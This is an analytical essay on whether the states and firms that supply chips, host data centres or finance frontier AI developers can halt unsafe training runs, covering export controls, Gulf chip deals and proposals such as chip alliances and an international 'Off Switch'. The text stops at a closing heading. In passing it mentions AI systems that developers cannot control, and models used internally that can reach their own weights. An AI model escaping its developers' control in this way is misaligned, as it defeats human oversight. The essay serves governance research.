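# Whether states and firms that host, supply or finance AI developers can halt unsafe training

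## Who hosts, supplies and finances AI developers, and what each can withhold

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are produced by training runs. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, try to train models at or near the highest capability of the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and all of them depend on outsiders to some degree. Other firms make most of their chips and often own the buildings that house the chips. Utilities sell the developers electricity, investors provide money, and governments grant or refuse permits and licences.

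A state or firm that judges a training run unsafe might try to stop it by withdrawing support. But few states or firms provide everything a developer needs. A developer that loses one landlord may find another, and if a state bans a data centre, the company may build it across the border. A state or firm's power to stop a run therefore depends on which input it controls and who else could supply it.

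### What a training run needs and who controls it

The largest cost is compute, meaning chips and the time they spend computing. It accounts for 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which figures exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

Very few firms make these chips, and some steps depend on a single firm. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that TSMC packages with the processor, and in late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest limit on output. Nvidia, an American company, designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the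 end of 2025. Because its chips are powerful, they provide over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. Analysts call a step like ASML's or TSMC's a chokepoint because very few actors control it and nobody can replace them quickly.

Cutting off supply at a chokepoint works slowly, however. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, the supply of future chips would fall, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. Leading chips stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A developer cut off from new chips would fall behind its rivals well before it had to stop training.

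Data centre owners have a more immediate hold over developers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone has about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) names Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave as OpenAI's main compute providers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. A host's threat to withhold compute can therefore matter a great deal to OpenAI and Anthropic but hardly at all to Google, which uses its own data centres and also hosts Anthropic, a competitor. These roles can change quickly. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus data centres in Memphis for its own models and in 2026 agreed to rent one of them to Anthropic.

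AI developers have been spreading their business across more cloud providers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent. A developer that lost a provider might not be able to rent the rest at short notice, however. Other customers are using it, and hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

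Utilities and grid operators supply electricity, and they mainly control how soon a data centre can get it. New data centres wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimated that a one-year delay would cost roughly $550 million over the facility's life. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. Developers have responded by generating power on site. Colossus, for example, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. But turbines also involve a wait, since GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold its output through 2028. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct the state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and presumably could direct them to do the opposite.

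The influence of financiers is harder to establish. The big cloud companies fund much of their construction from profits, so outside lenders have little influence over them. OpenAI and Anthropic have needed investors to cover enormous costs; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Rising revenue is reducing that dependence, most obviously at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Lenders to new data centres may have more influence than investors in the developers themselves, because many projects must secure debt before construction, and a delay can force a renegotiation or end the deal.

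No outside party controls a developer's staff in a comparable way. A government can refuse visas and a rival can hire researchers away, as Meta tried to do in 2025 with very large pay packages, but neither can withdraw a developer's workforce on a given day. The employees could do so themselves if enough of them left together. Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard compute as the input most open to deliberate policy, partly because it is physical and a government can track where it is and who owns it.

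Finally, governments at several levels can withhold legal permission. Local authorities decide whether a data centre can be built, and legislators in states including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. Their reasons have mostly been electricity prices and fears for jobs, so people with the power to restrict training may not be concerned with training itself. National governments can regulate developers directly and impose export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, tightening and loosening them several times.

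### Home, host and supplier states

A developer's home state is the country under whose law it is incorporated and run. OpenAI's is the United States. A host state has a developer's offices or data centres on its territory, as the United Arab Emirates does with Amazon's. A supplier state can block the export of something the developer needs. Taiwan is the clearest example, because virtually all of the advanced chips that train and run the leading models come from there, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. One country can fill several roles. The United States is home to most frontier developers, hosts most of their chips, and is a supplier state for Nvidia's foreign customers.

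The newest estimate, based on customs records, is that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 entry). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the older, often-quoted figures of about 75 per cent and 15 per cent, based on the performance of known large clusters. The methods differ too much for the two estimates to show that China's share has fallen.

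Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, whose count leaves out smuggled chips. Its median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the median would raise the Chinese share by about three percentage points, most of the way to 10 per cent. The count also leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit such rentals, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, advise treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is hidden. These gaps don't threaten the American lead, but they leave outsiders with a poor idea of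 Chinese training capacity.

Several states can claim authority over the same data centre. A state may regulate conduct on its soil under the territorial principle of international law, and its own citizens and companies wherever they act under the nationality principle. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Kenya, Kenya can claim authority because the building is there, the United States can because the operator is American, and a third government may do so if its residents' data is on the servers. The United States and China have both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

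*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how far the nationality principle reaches. Using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024, it catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing $360 billion of investment. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but their share weighted by investment was 48 per cent, and 56 per cent among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies' share of investment was 5 per cent, and that of confirmed domestic operators was 11 per cent. The small domestic share is awkward for governments that paid for local data centres in the name of digital sovereignty.

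From this the researchers estimated the total reach of American law. They took an industry figure that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity lies inside the United States, and added the American-operated share of everything else:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

About 76 per cent of global capacity could therefore fall under some American claim. The estimate is rough, as its makers say. They could identify no operator for 36 per cent of the investment value, they used money as a stand-in for computing power, and Chinese projects are surely under-reported. The 54 per cent also describes data centres in general, and AI chips are more concentrated in America than data centres are. The total changes little, to about 81 per cent (0.72 + (0.18 × 0.48)), if one uses the customs-based shares and assumes that American firms operate nothing in China.

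A government that claims authority over an operator abroad may still be unable to make it cut off a customer. That depends on the government's means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate over such claims with the countries concerned. The advantage of going through operators is that they can act on chips already in place, which export controls cannot do.

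### Training a model and running it

Almost all of this leverage applies to building a model. Frontier projects require tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with a capacity of more than 200 megawatts. Few companies can build a site that large, and it would be hard to hide.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. One copy of even a very large model typically fits on a single server of eight chips or a rack holding several dozen. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how smaller models run on ordinary servers or consumer hardware once someone has downloaded the weights, and adds that most countries have no prospect of training such models themselves. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell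 more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, a drop that training costs have not matched.

Data centre owners keep some leverage over a company that serves millions of customers after training ends, because the company still needs large data centres to run many copies of its model. A government that wants one system for its own use, or a thief who has stolen the weights, does not need those data centres. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, so control over chips and buildings is much less effective once the weights exist.

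### What withholding support can do

"Stopping" a developer can mean several things. An outsider may halt a training run, so that the model is never made. It may delay the run by months or years. It may let training proceed only once the developer meets conditions, such as a safety test or an inspection. Or it may block the release of the finished model. Blocking release protects the public from harm from customers' use of the model, but it comes too late if the model's existence is itself the danger, because the developer can still use it internally and someone may steal it.

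Before any countermove by the developer, the levers work roughly as follows.

| Holder | What it can withhold | Effect on a run under way | Effect on later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, the Netherlands | New lithography machines | None | Fewer chips, years later |
| TSMC, memory makers, Nvidia, Taiwan | New chips | Little | Delay, or training on older chips |
| Compute provider | Rented chips | Halt, if the developer has no other compute | Delay; conditions in the contract |
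| Utility | Power and grid connections | Halt, if it may lawfully disconnect the site and the site has no power of its own | Delay |
| Investors and lenders | New money | Little, if the funds are already there | Smaller or later runs; conditions |
| Host state | Permits and use of its territory | Halt at that site | Conditions, delay or a move elsewhere |
| Home state | The developer's legal permission to operate | Halt at every site, if the developer obeys | Any of the four effects |

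Apart from the home state and the makers at the chokepoints, these holders can withhold only some of what a developer needs. OpenAI rented about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and a site as large as Abilene was then would have been about a tenth of that. If the landlord had closed such a site, OpenAI could have tried to move the work to chips that were serving customers or running experiments. A developer's slack is the compute it can divert in this way to protect a training run. The move would have been disruptive, because a run works best on chips packed closely together, but it would probably only have delayed the run and cost a lot of money.

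Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state or bloc hosting even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline. They compare such a host to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. That seems right, but it is harder to tell whether the damage would persuade a developer to abandon a run, and the size of the share doesn't settle that.

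The outsider also has to decide that the training is unsafe. Training is unsafe if it is likely to produce a system that its developer cannot control or secure, or if it goes ahead while stated safety requirements remain unmet. Unmet requirements are easier to establish because the requirements are written down, although it matters a good deal whether a regulator or the developer wrote them. The chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist has to be forecast, and a developer with billions at stake will forecast it differently from a neighbouring state that bears some of the risk and gets little of the revenue.

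Researchers also disagree about where the danger comes from. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think much of it comes from authoritarian governments taking the lead, because such governments suppress bad news, and because a close race tempts democracies to cut corners. On that reasoning, an ally that halted an American run might make the world less safe. Gomes expects restrictions to drive activity from places that auditors can partly see to places they can't. The European Union's AI Act uses a computation threshold instead of a forecast. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer. A regulator can estimate that number, but it measures the size of a training run, and Gomes objects that someone can strip the safeguards from a finished model with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

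## The view that control of chips and territory gives outsiders a working brake

Many researchers in AI governance think that outsiders already have the basic means to halt unsafe training. A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Only compute is a physical product made in someone else's factory, so its suppliers can set conditions. On this view, the states and firms that supply or house chips should require safe training and cut off developers that refuse.

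### Why compute is easier to withhold than data or ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument at length, basing it on four properties of AI chips. Its nineteen authors included OpenAI staff, academics and policy researchers.

Large-scale training is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A data centre that size can cost billions of dollars, and its owner has to apply for permits and power. Outsiders can therefore find most of the sites where a developer could train a frontier model, although a determined state might hide a data centre underground or inside a factory.

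Compute is also easy to measure. An inspector can count the chips, and each type has a known speed, so the most that a site could train is a matter of multiplication:

computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold. A regulator can base a rule on that number, whereas nobody can measure a research team's talent as precisely.

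Chips are excludable too, meaning whoever has them can stop others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting the network or the power. Information is different because it is very easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

The last property is that supply is concentrated at chokepoints such as ASML and TSMC. Newcomers can't quickly replace them, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

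Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on four properties, which are detectability, quantifiability, excludability and concentration of supply. They rate no other input to AI development high on any of them. A supplier can therefore locate a large training site, estimate what it could train and refuse to equip it, and the developer will have trouble finding another source.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to act on training as well as on release, because running or stealing a finished model is much easier than training one. They add that a model used internally may be especially dangerous if it can access the company's code and its own weights.

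The four properties are a good argument that somebody can control compute, but they don't establish that an outsider with part of the supply can. A data centre owner can exclude a developer from its own chips but not from anyone else's, so its refusal can halt training only if the developer has few other suppliers. That condition holds for TSMC, which has hardly any competitors, but much less so for cloud companies, which compete for the same customers.

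### Licences with conditions

The main instrument in use today is the export licence. The exporter needs a government's permission, so the government can attach conditions to it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is in charge of these licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips bound for China would be refused with case-by-case review.

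The conditions appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and production for China may not take factory capacity away from Americans. The buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely. None of these conditions restricts how the buyer trains its models.

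The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created an approval scheme in October 2024 for data centres abroad. Those that met security standards in advance could get American chips more easily. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that the US government might also ask for on-site reviews, new reporting and security commitments from the host government.

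In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend this kind of bargain to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. It divided countries into three groups: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed states such as China and Russia that already could not buy the chips, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule aimed to give destinations that accepted safety and security measures the most advanced American models and the large clusters needed to train them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on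 advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

The Diffusion Rule was probably the closest any government has come to the policy that compute governance researchers recommend. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). The rescission also ended the approval scheme for data centres and the control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

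The November rule is narrower, but it goes further in one respect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An operator can't avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work between linked sites.

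Until then, export controls had little effect on chips already in place. Now an operator abroad that starts renting this much capacity to Chinese companies needs American permission even if the chips are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Holland & Knight point out that the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company.

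American export law can already depend on what happens in a training run abroad, or at least on who the run is for. A government could presumably write the same kind of rule around a safety test. That is good evidence that this kind of rule could do what its advocates want, although nobody has used it that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the current rule's official purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

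Sastry and colleagues describe tools that would work more directly, though they call them highly speculative. A chip could carry a digital certificate that a regulator periodically renews, and could slow down or stop working when the certificate expires. Chips could also refuse to start a very large job until several parties had signed it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. An outsider whose signature was required could veto a training run. But Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes can also block desirable work, and that attackers could exploit a remote shutdown mechanism.

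The simplest suggestion from Sastry and colleagues needs no new hardware. Cloud companies would give developers large amounts of compute only if the developers met certain requirements, such as submitting the results of an audit. Regulators would set the requirements, because cloud companies make money by renting out more capacity.

### Alliances of chip suppliers

A supplier state can set conditions alone, but other suppliers may undercut it. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024), one of Sastry's co-authors, proposed an alliance to prevent that. He pointed out that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the international system for nuclear energy.

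Members of the alliance would commit to regulating frontier development at home under common safety standards and to sharing the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries. They would also commit to keeping non-members from undercutting the agreement, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. A central body would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. International experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to frontier hardware and software.

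O'Keefe argues for sharing the benefits on practical as well as moral grounds. Safety rules are expensive, and a country that gets nothing from the agreement has little reason to pay for them. But if members receive chips and model weights, a state could take its share and then leave, a problem O'Keefe doesn't claim to have solved.

A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), has a stricter entry condition. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

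Both plans would work best against a country outside the alliance or a small one inside it. The United States would be much harder to stop. O'Keefe expects it to lead the group, and its companies design most of the chips. He wants procedures that restrain powerful members from acting alone, but if an American developer were training unsafely with its government's approval, the allies would have to withhold TSMC's chips and ASML's machines from the United States.

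Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries to bargain with the United States. They would keep supplying it with chips and chip-making equipment in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. To make the bargain credible, they would have to be willing to sell to China instead. They would also build data centres and buy shares in the developers. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

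The author concedes that the threat to supply China is far outside what politicians would now consider. A more basic problem, for halting unsafe training, is that the plan mainly demands access. A country that trades chips for the use of the next model wants somebody to train that model. The plan also demands a pause, but as a response to America being on its way to overwhelming dominance, and the author thinks Washington might refuse because a pause would be a large sacrifice if the technical risk seemed low. The author also thinks stronger middle powers could press both superpowers to slow down, or could make the race worse.

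### What the United States asked of the Gulf states

The fullest test of conditional supply has been in the Gulf. In 2024 American technology companies were short of electricity at home and looked to countries that could build power stations quickly. G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, was building data centres as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft. Amazon committed $5.3 billion to data centres in Saudi Arabia. Researchers told Transformer that China might steal models from such sites, and that Gulf companies might smuggle chips to China or rent them to Chinese customers. One of them, Konstantin Pilz, also worried that the host country would have more influence over safety rules and who could use the chips.

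In mid-September 2024 Microsoft was still waiting for US licences to ship some of the components for its G42 deal. G42 said it was cutting ties to Chinese suppliers and would not do business with any company on the American export control list. Saudi Arabia reportedly took steps to limit its involvement with Chinese firms. Transformer describes all this as an informal exchange of chips for concessions.

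The United States and the UAE formalized their arrangement in May 2025 by signing a framework on AI cooperation. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, the American approvals depended on the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The UAE also promised to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. Two months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended more partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute.

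In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most generous exemptions from export licensing. Advanced chips still require a licence unless they are going to the UAE government, eight American companies, G42 or G42's cloud division, Core42. The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The rule requires the two companies to become American or secure renewed approval by then.

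Nobody seems to know what G42 would have to do to become an American company. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause. It might mean incorporating in a US state, selling a majority stake to an American buyer, or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate board. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. June Park, a political economist quoted in *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (EnterpriseAM, 2026), thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to seek an extension than to restructure the company.

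G42 has given up Chinese suppliers and the freedom to trade with companies on the American list, and it may yet give up being an Emirati company. These large concessions concern China, investment and ownership, not how a developer trains a model, what tests it performs or when it should stop.

The reasons for relaxing the controls had just as little to do with safe training. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE* that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investment there. If a condition on training had been in force, officials would have had to weigh it against all three.

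The Gulf case shows that a supplier can make a rich, ambitious customer change its behaviour, but the United States was in an unusually strong position. No other chip yet matches Nvidia's latest for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval. Few suppliers could make a comparable threat against OpenAI or Google. The UAE hosts American developers, and its investment fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In theory the UAE could set conditions of its own, but it would be threatening companies from the country that controls its chip supply.

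### Chip controls as preparation for a halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, think that conditions on individual countries or companies are not enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that developers are on course to build AI that far surpasses humans without knowing how to control it, and that the likely result is human extinction. They want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it to impose a Halt, an international moratorium lasting until researchers had good reason to think that development could safely resume, which might take decades.

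Controls on specialised chips are central to this plan, but they serve a different purpose than in O'Keefe's scheme, where a developer that meets the standards gets its chips and continues its work. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could currently meet an adequate standard for the most advanced systems, so they want governments to be able to refuse everyone.

Barnett and Scher compare the Halt with three alternatives. In the first, governments continue to regulate lightly while companies race one another and release powerful models to anyone. In the second, the United States runs a national project to get ahead of its rivals. They consider the risk of losing control of AI high in both. A national project might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but the country able to halt training would itself be racing. The third is a stand-off in which states threaten to sabotage each other's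 projects. They rate its risk of losing control as medium and its risk of war as high. The risk of war also counts against Forethought's kill switches.

Much of this depends on how dangerous one expects the next generations of AI to be. Someone who thinks the risks are manageable will see a decades-long moratorium as an enormous waste. Barnett and Scher answer that even sceptics should want the ability to stop, because they might change their minds or need it against terrorism. That seems a reasonable argument for preparing, but it leaves open who could be trusted with the power to stop AI development.

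A halt would also need proof that other countries were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes first finding the chips, then ruling out facilities too small to matter and checking that the rest are not doing large training runs. Export controls would help by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to agree. If those controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the United States might be able to control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the methods they examine need years of further research, but inspectors could visit data centres and count chips straight away.

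### What the view needs to be true

All these proposals assume that the developer cannot find a substitute before the run would have finished, or before the delay stops mattering. The suppliers that are hardest to replace, such as ASML, are also the slowest to have an effect, while a cloud company can act at once but is easier to replace. Substitutes can also appear over the longer term, and O'Keefe accepts that the alliance he proposes would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside it.

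The holder also has to be willing to use its leverage for this purpose, even when doing so hurts its own interests. The record is discouraging, because the United States has attached conditions to chips many times, and those described above served its rivalry with China, its own industry or its foreign policy. Chip-making allies would risk American retaliation and lose sales, and a cloud company would lose one of its largest customers. An advocate can reply that no government has yet been convinced that a particular training run was leading to catastrophe, and that a convinced government would act differently. That may well be right, but the brake then depends on persuading the holder, however good the controls are.

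Even a state or firm willing to use its control of chips or territory needs a way to detect unsafe training. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, and customs records can suggest how many chips it contains. Neither shows whether the chips are training a frontier model, serving customers or forecasting the weather, or whether the developer has met its safety requirements. Someone inside the data centre has to report what the chips are doing, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this would raise privacy concerns.

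Finally, the holder must be able to stop the run once it has seen the danger. A chip-making state can at most refuse the next shipment unless it has some authority over the chips it has already sold. The November 2026 rule gives the United States a limited form of that authority. For now, the penalty under the rule is the loss of future chips, so a developer that already has enough chips could finish its run.

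## The view that training is rearranged or moved rather than stopped

A developer that loses part of its support can continue the disputed training run by taking chips away from other work, renting replacements, or moving to a country that makes fewer demands. If it gives up the run, a rival can take over the chips and train a similar model. People who hold this view can accept that compute is physical and easy to withhold, but they doubt that withholding some of it reduces the total amount of unsafe training.

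### How a developer protects the run it values most

In an illustrative case, a developer has 100 units of compute, of which 40 go to the disputed training run and 60 to serving customers and running experiments. A supplier of 30 units decides that the run is unsafe and withdraws, which leaves the developer with 70. The developer keeps the run at 40 and cuts everything else from 60 to 30. Customers get slower service and researchers wait longer for chips, but the run finishes on the planned day and produces the same model.

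The general rule depends on what is left after the withdrawal. If the developer has C units in total, the run needs R and the supplier withdraws W, the run can continue at full speed as long as

C − W ≥ R, which is the same as W ≤ C − R

The developer's slack, C − R, is 60 units here. The supplier would have to withdraw more than 60 units to affect the run, and even then the run would slow down before it stopped. A withdrawal of 70 would leave 30 units, on which a run planned for 100 days would take about 133. If the developer could rent 10 replacement units elsewhere in time, it could lose 70 without any effect on the run.

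A small supplier can disrupt a training run more if the run is using its chips. If the supplier provides 30 of the 40 units of compute that the run is using, withdrawing them interrupts the run, even though the developer has plenty of compute elsewhere. So to interrupt a run, a supplier has to withdraw either more compute than the developer has spare or the compute that the run is using.

Stopping work at one site may only delay training. Peter Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers save many copies of a model's weights during training, and that the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. The developer can load the latest copy onto other chips and continue, losing the time needed to free those chips and redo the work done since the last save. A supplier can halt the run for good only if the developer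 has no other site large enough to finish it.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much room a real developer has to rearrange its computing. The company's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares on the stock market, became public in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated from it that at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went on serving paying customers and up to 7 per cent on free users, which leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so it can presumably move chips between uses fairly freely.

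The S-1 doesn't disclose how much a single run takes. If a disputed run took 40 per cent, as in the example, about 26 per cent would remain for other research and internal use and 34 per cent for customers and free users. If a supplier then removed 30 per cent of the total, Anthropic could keep the run going by cutting all of its other research and internal use and taking only 4 points from people using Claude. In practice the company would spread the cuts differently, since some of the other research probably supports the run, but it could still cut a lot before it reached the run itself.

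These cuts would be expensive. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more compute than it has, and each dollar it spent on compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost seven dollars of revenue. A developer that cuts customer capacity gives up its most profitable activity, and one that cuts research may fall behind on its next model. A supplier can therefore make a disputed run very expensive. This limits the view but does not refute it, because a developer that expects the finished model to decide its future may well accept the expense.

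Suppliers could also withdraw together. In the example, the run would still have just enough capacity if two suppliers of 30 units each withdrew, but losing a third would leave it with 10 units and make it take four times as long. This is a better reply, although renting from several providers gives developers some protection. Anthropic also uses four families of chips, but software written for one family needs work before it runs well on another, so spare Amazon chips might be of little use to a run built for Google's.

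SpaceX may be the host Anthropic depends on most. Their deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At that rate, it would account for roughly 36 per cent of the combined average yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest contracts, based on estimates from Tom's Hardware. From early 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's position would then be similar to that of the supplier of 30 in the example, and its withdrawal would probably fail to stop a run for the same reason. The notice period would also give Anthropic enough time to finish some runs and move others.

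Firms that host AI developers may lose more of their leverage over them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. It would still have to buy the chips, so the chipmakers at the supply chokepoints would keep their leverage.

### When a rival takes over the chips

Suppose the supplier does stop the run. It still has its 30 units of compute and will want to earn money from them. Suppose also that there are two frontier developers, A and B, with 100 units each. The supplier withdraws 30 from A and rents them to B, so A has 70 and B has 130. The supplier no longer takes part in A's training, but the frontier still has 200 units in total.

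Finding another user would be easy while computing capacity is scarce. SpaceX wouldn't need one, because it could take its chips back from Anthropic and use them to train xAI's Grok models.

The effect of the transfer depends on B. If B meets safety requirements that A ignored, the transfer is a gain, even though the total hasn't changed. If B is just as careless, the supplier has moved the danger from one company to another. And if B was already ahead, the extra chips might let it build the most dangerous model sooner. A supplier that wants to reduce the risk needs to know about the developer that would get the chips as well as the one it is refusing.

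CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), an opinion article, states this view in its broadest form: "If something can be done, it will be done", whether by another company or in another country. This is too strong a claim about frontier training, because very few organisations have the chips and staff for it, and some of them might not have started the same run for years. A rival that receives the chips may finish sooner than it otherwise would have, but that is not the same as the original run going ahead on schedule.

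Developers seem to take the danger from rivals seriously, or at least they cite it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A developer with those beliefs will think that giving up a training run hands the lead to someone else, and will use any slack it has to avoid doing so.

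This part of the view fails if the supplier leaves the chips idle, so that A has 70, B still has 100 and the total falls to 170. It also fails if the supplier imposes the same condition on every customer, because B then gains nothing by being next in line. Few suppliers would be willing or able to do either. A cloud company would have to give up rent from some of the world's most valuable equipment, and a condition on everyone works only if the customers can't all go elsewhere. TSMC could probably enforce such a condition. So could a state, for the chips on its territory, if it were prepared to switch them off and lose the investment.

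### Whether a developer can leave its home state

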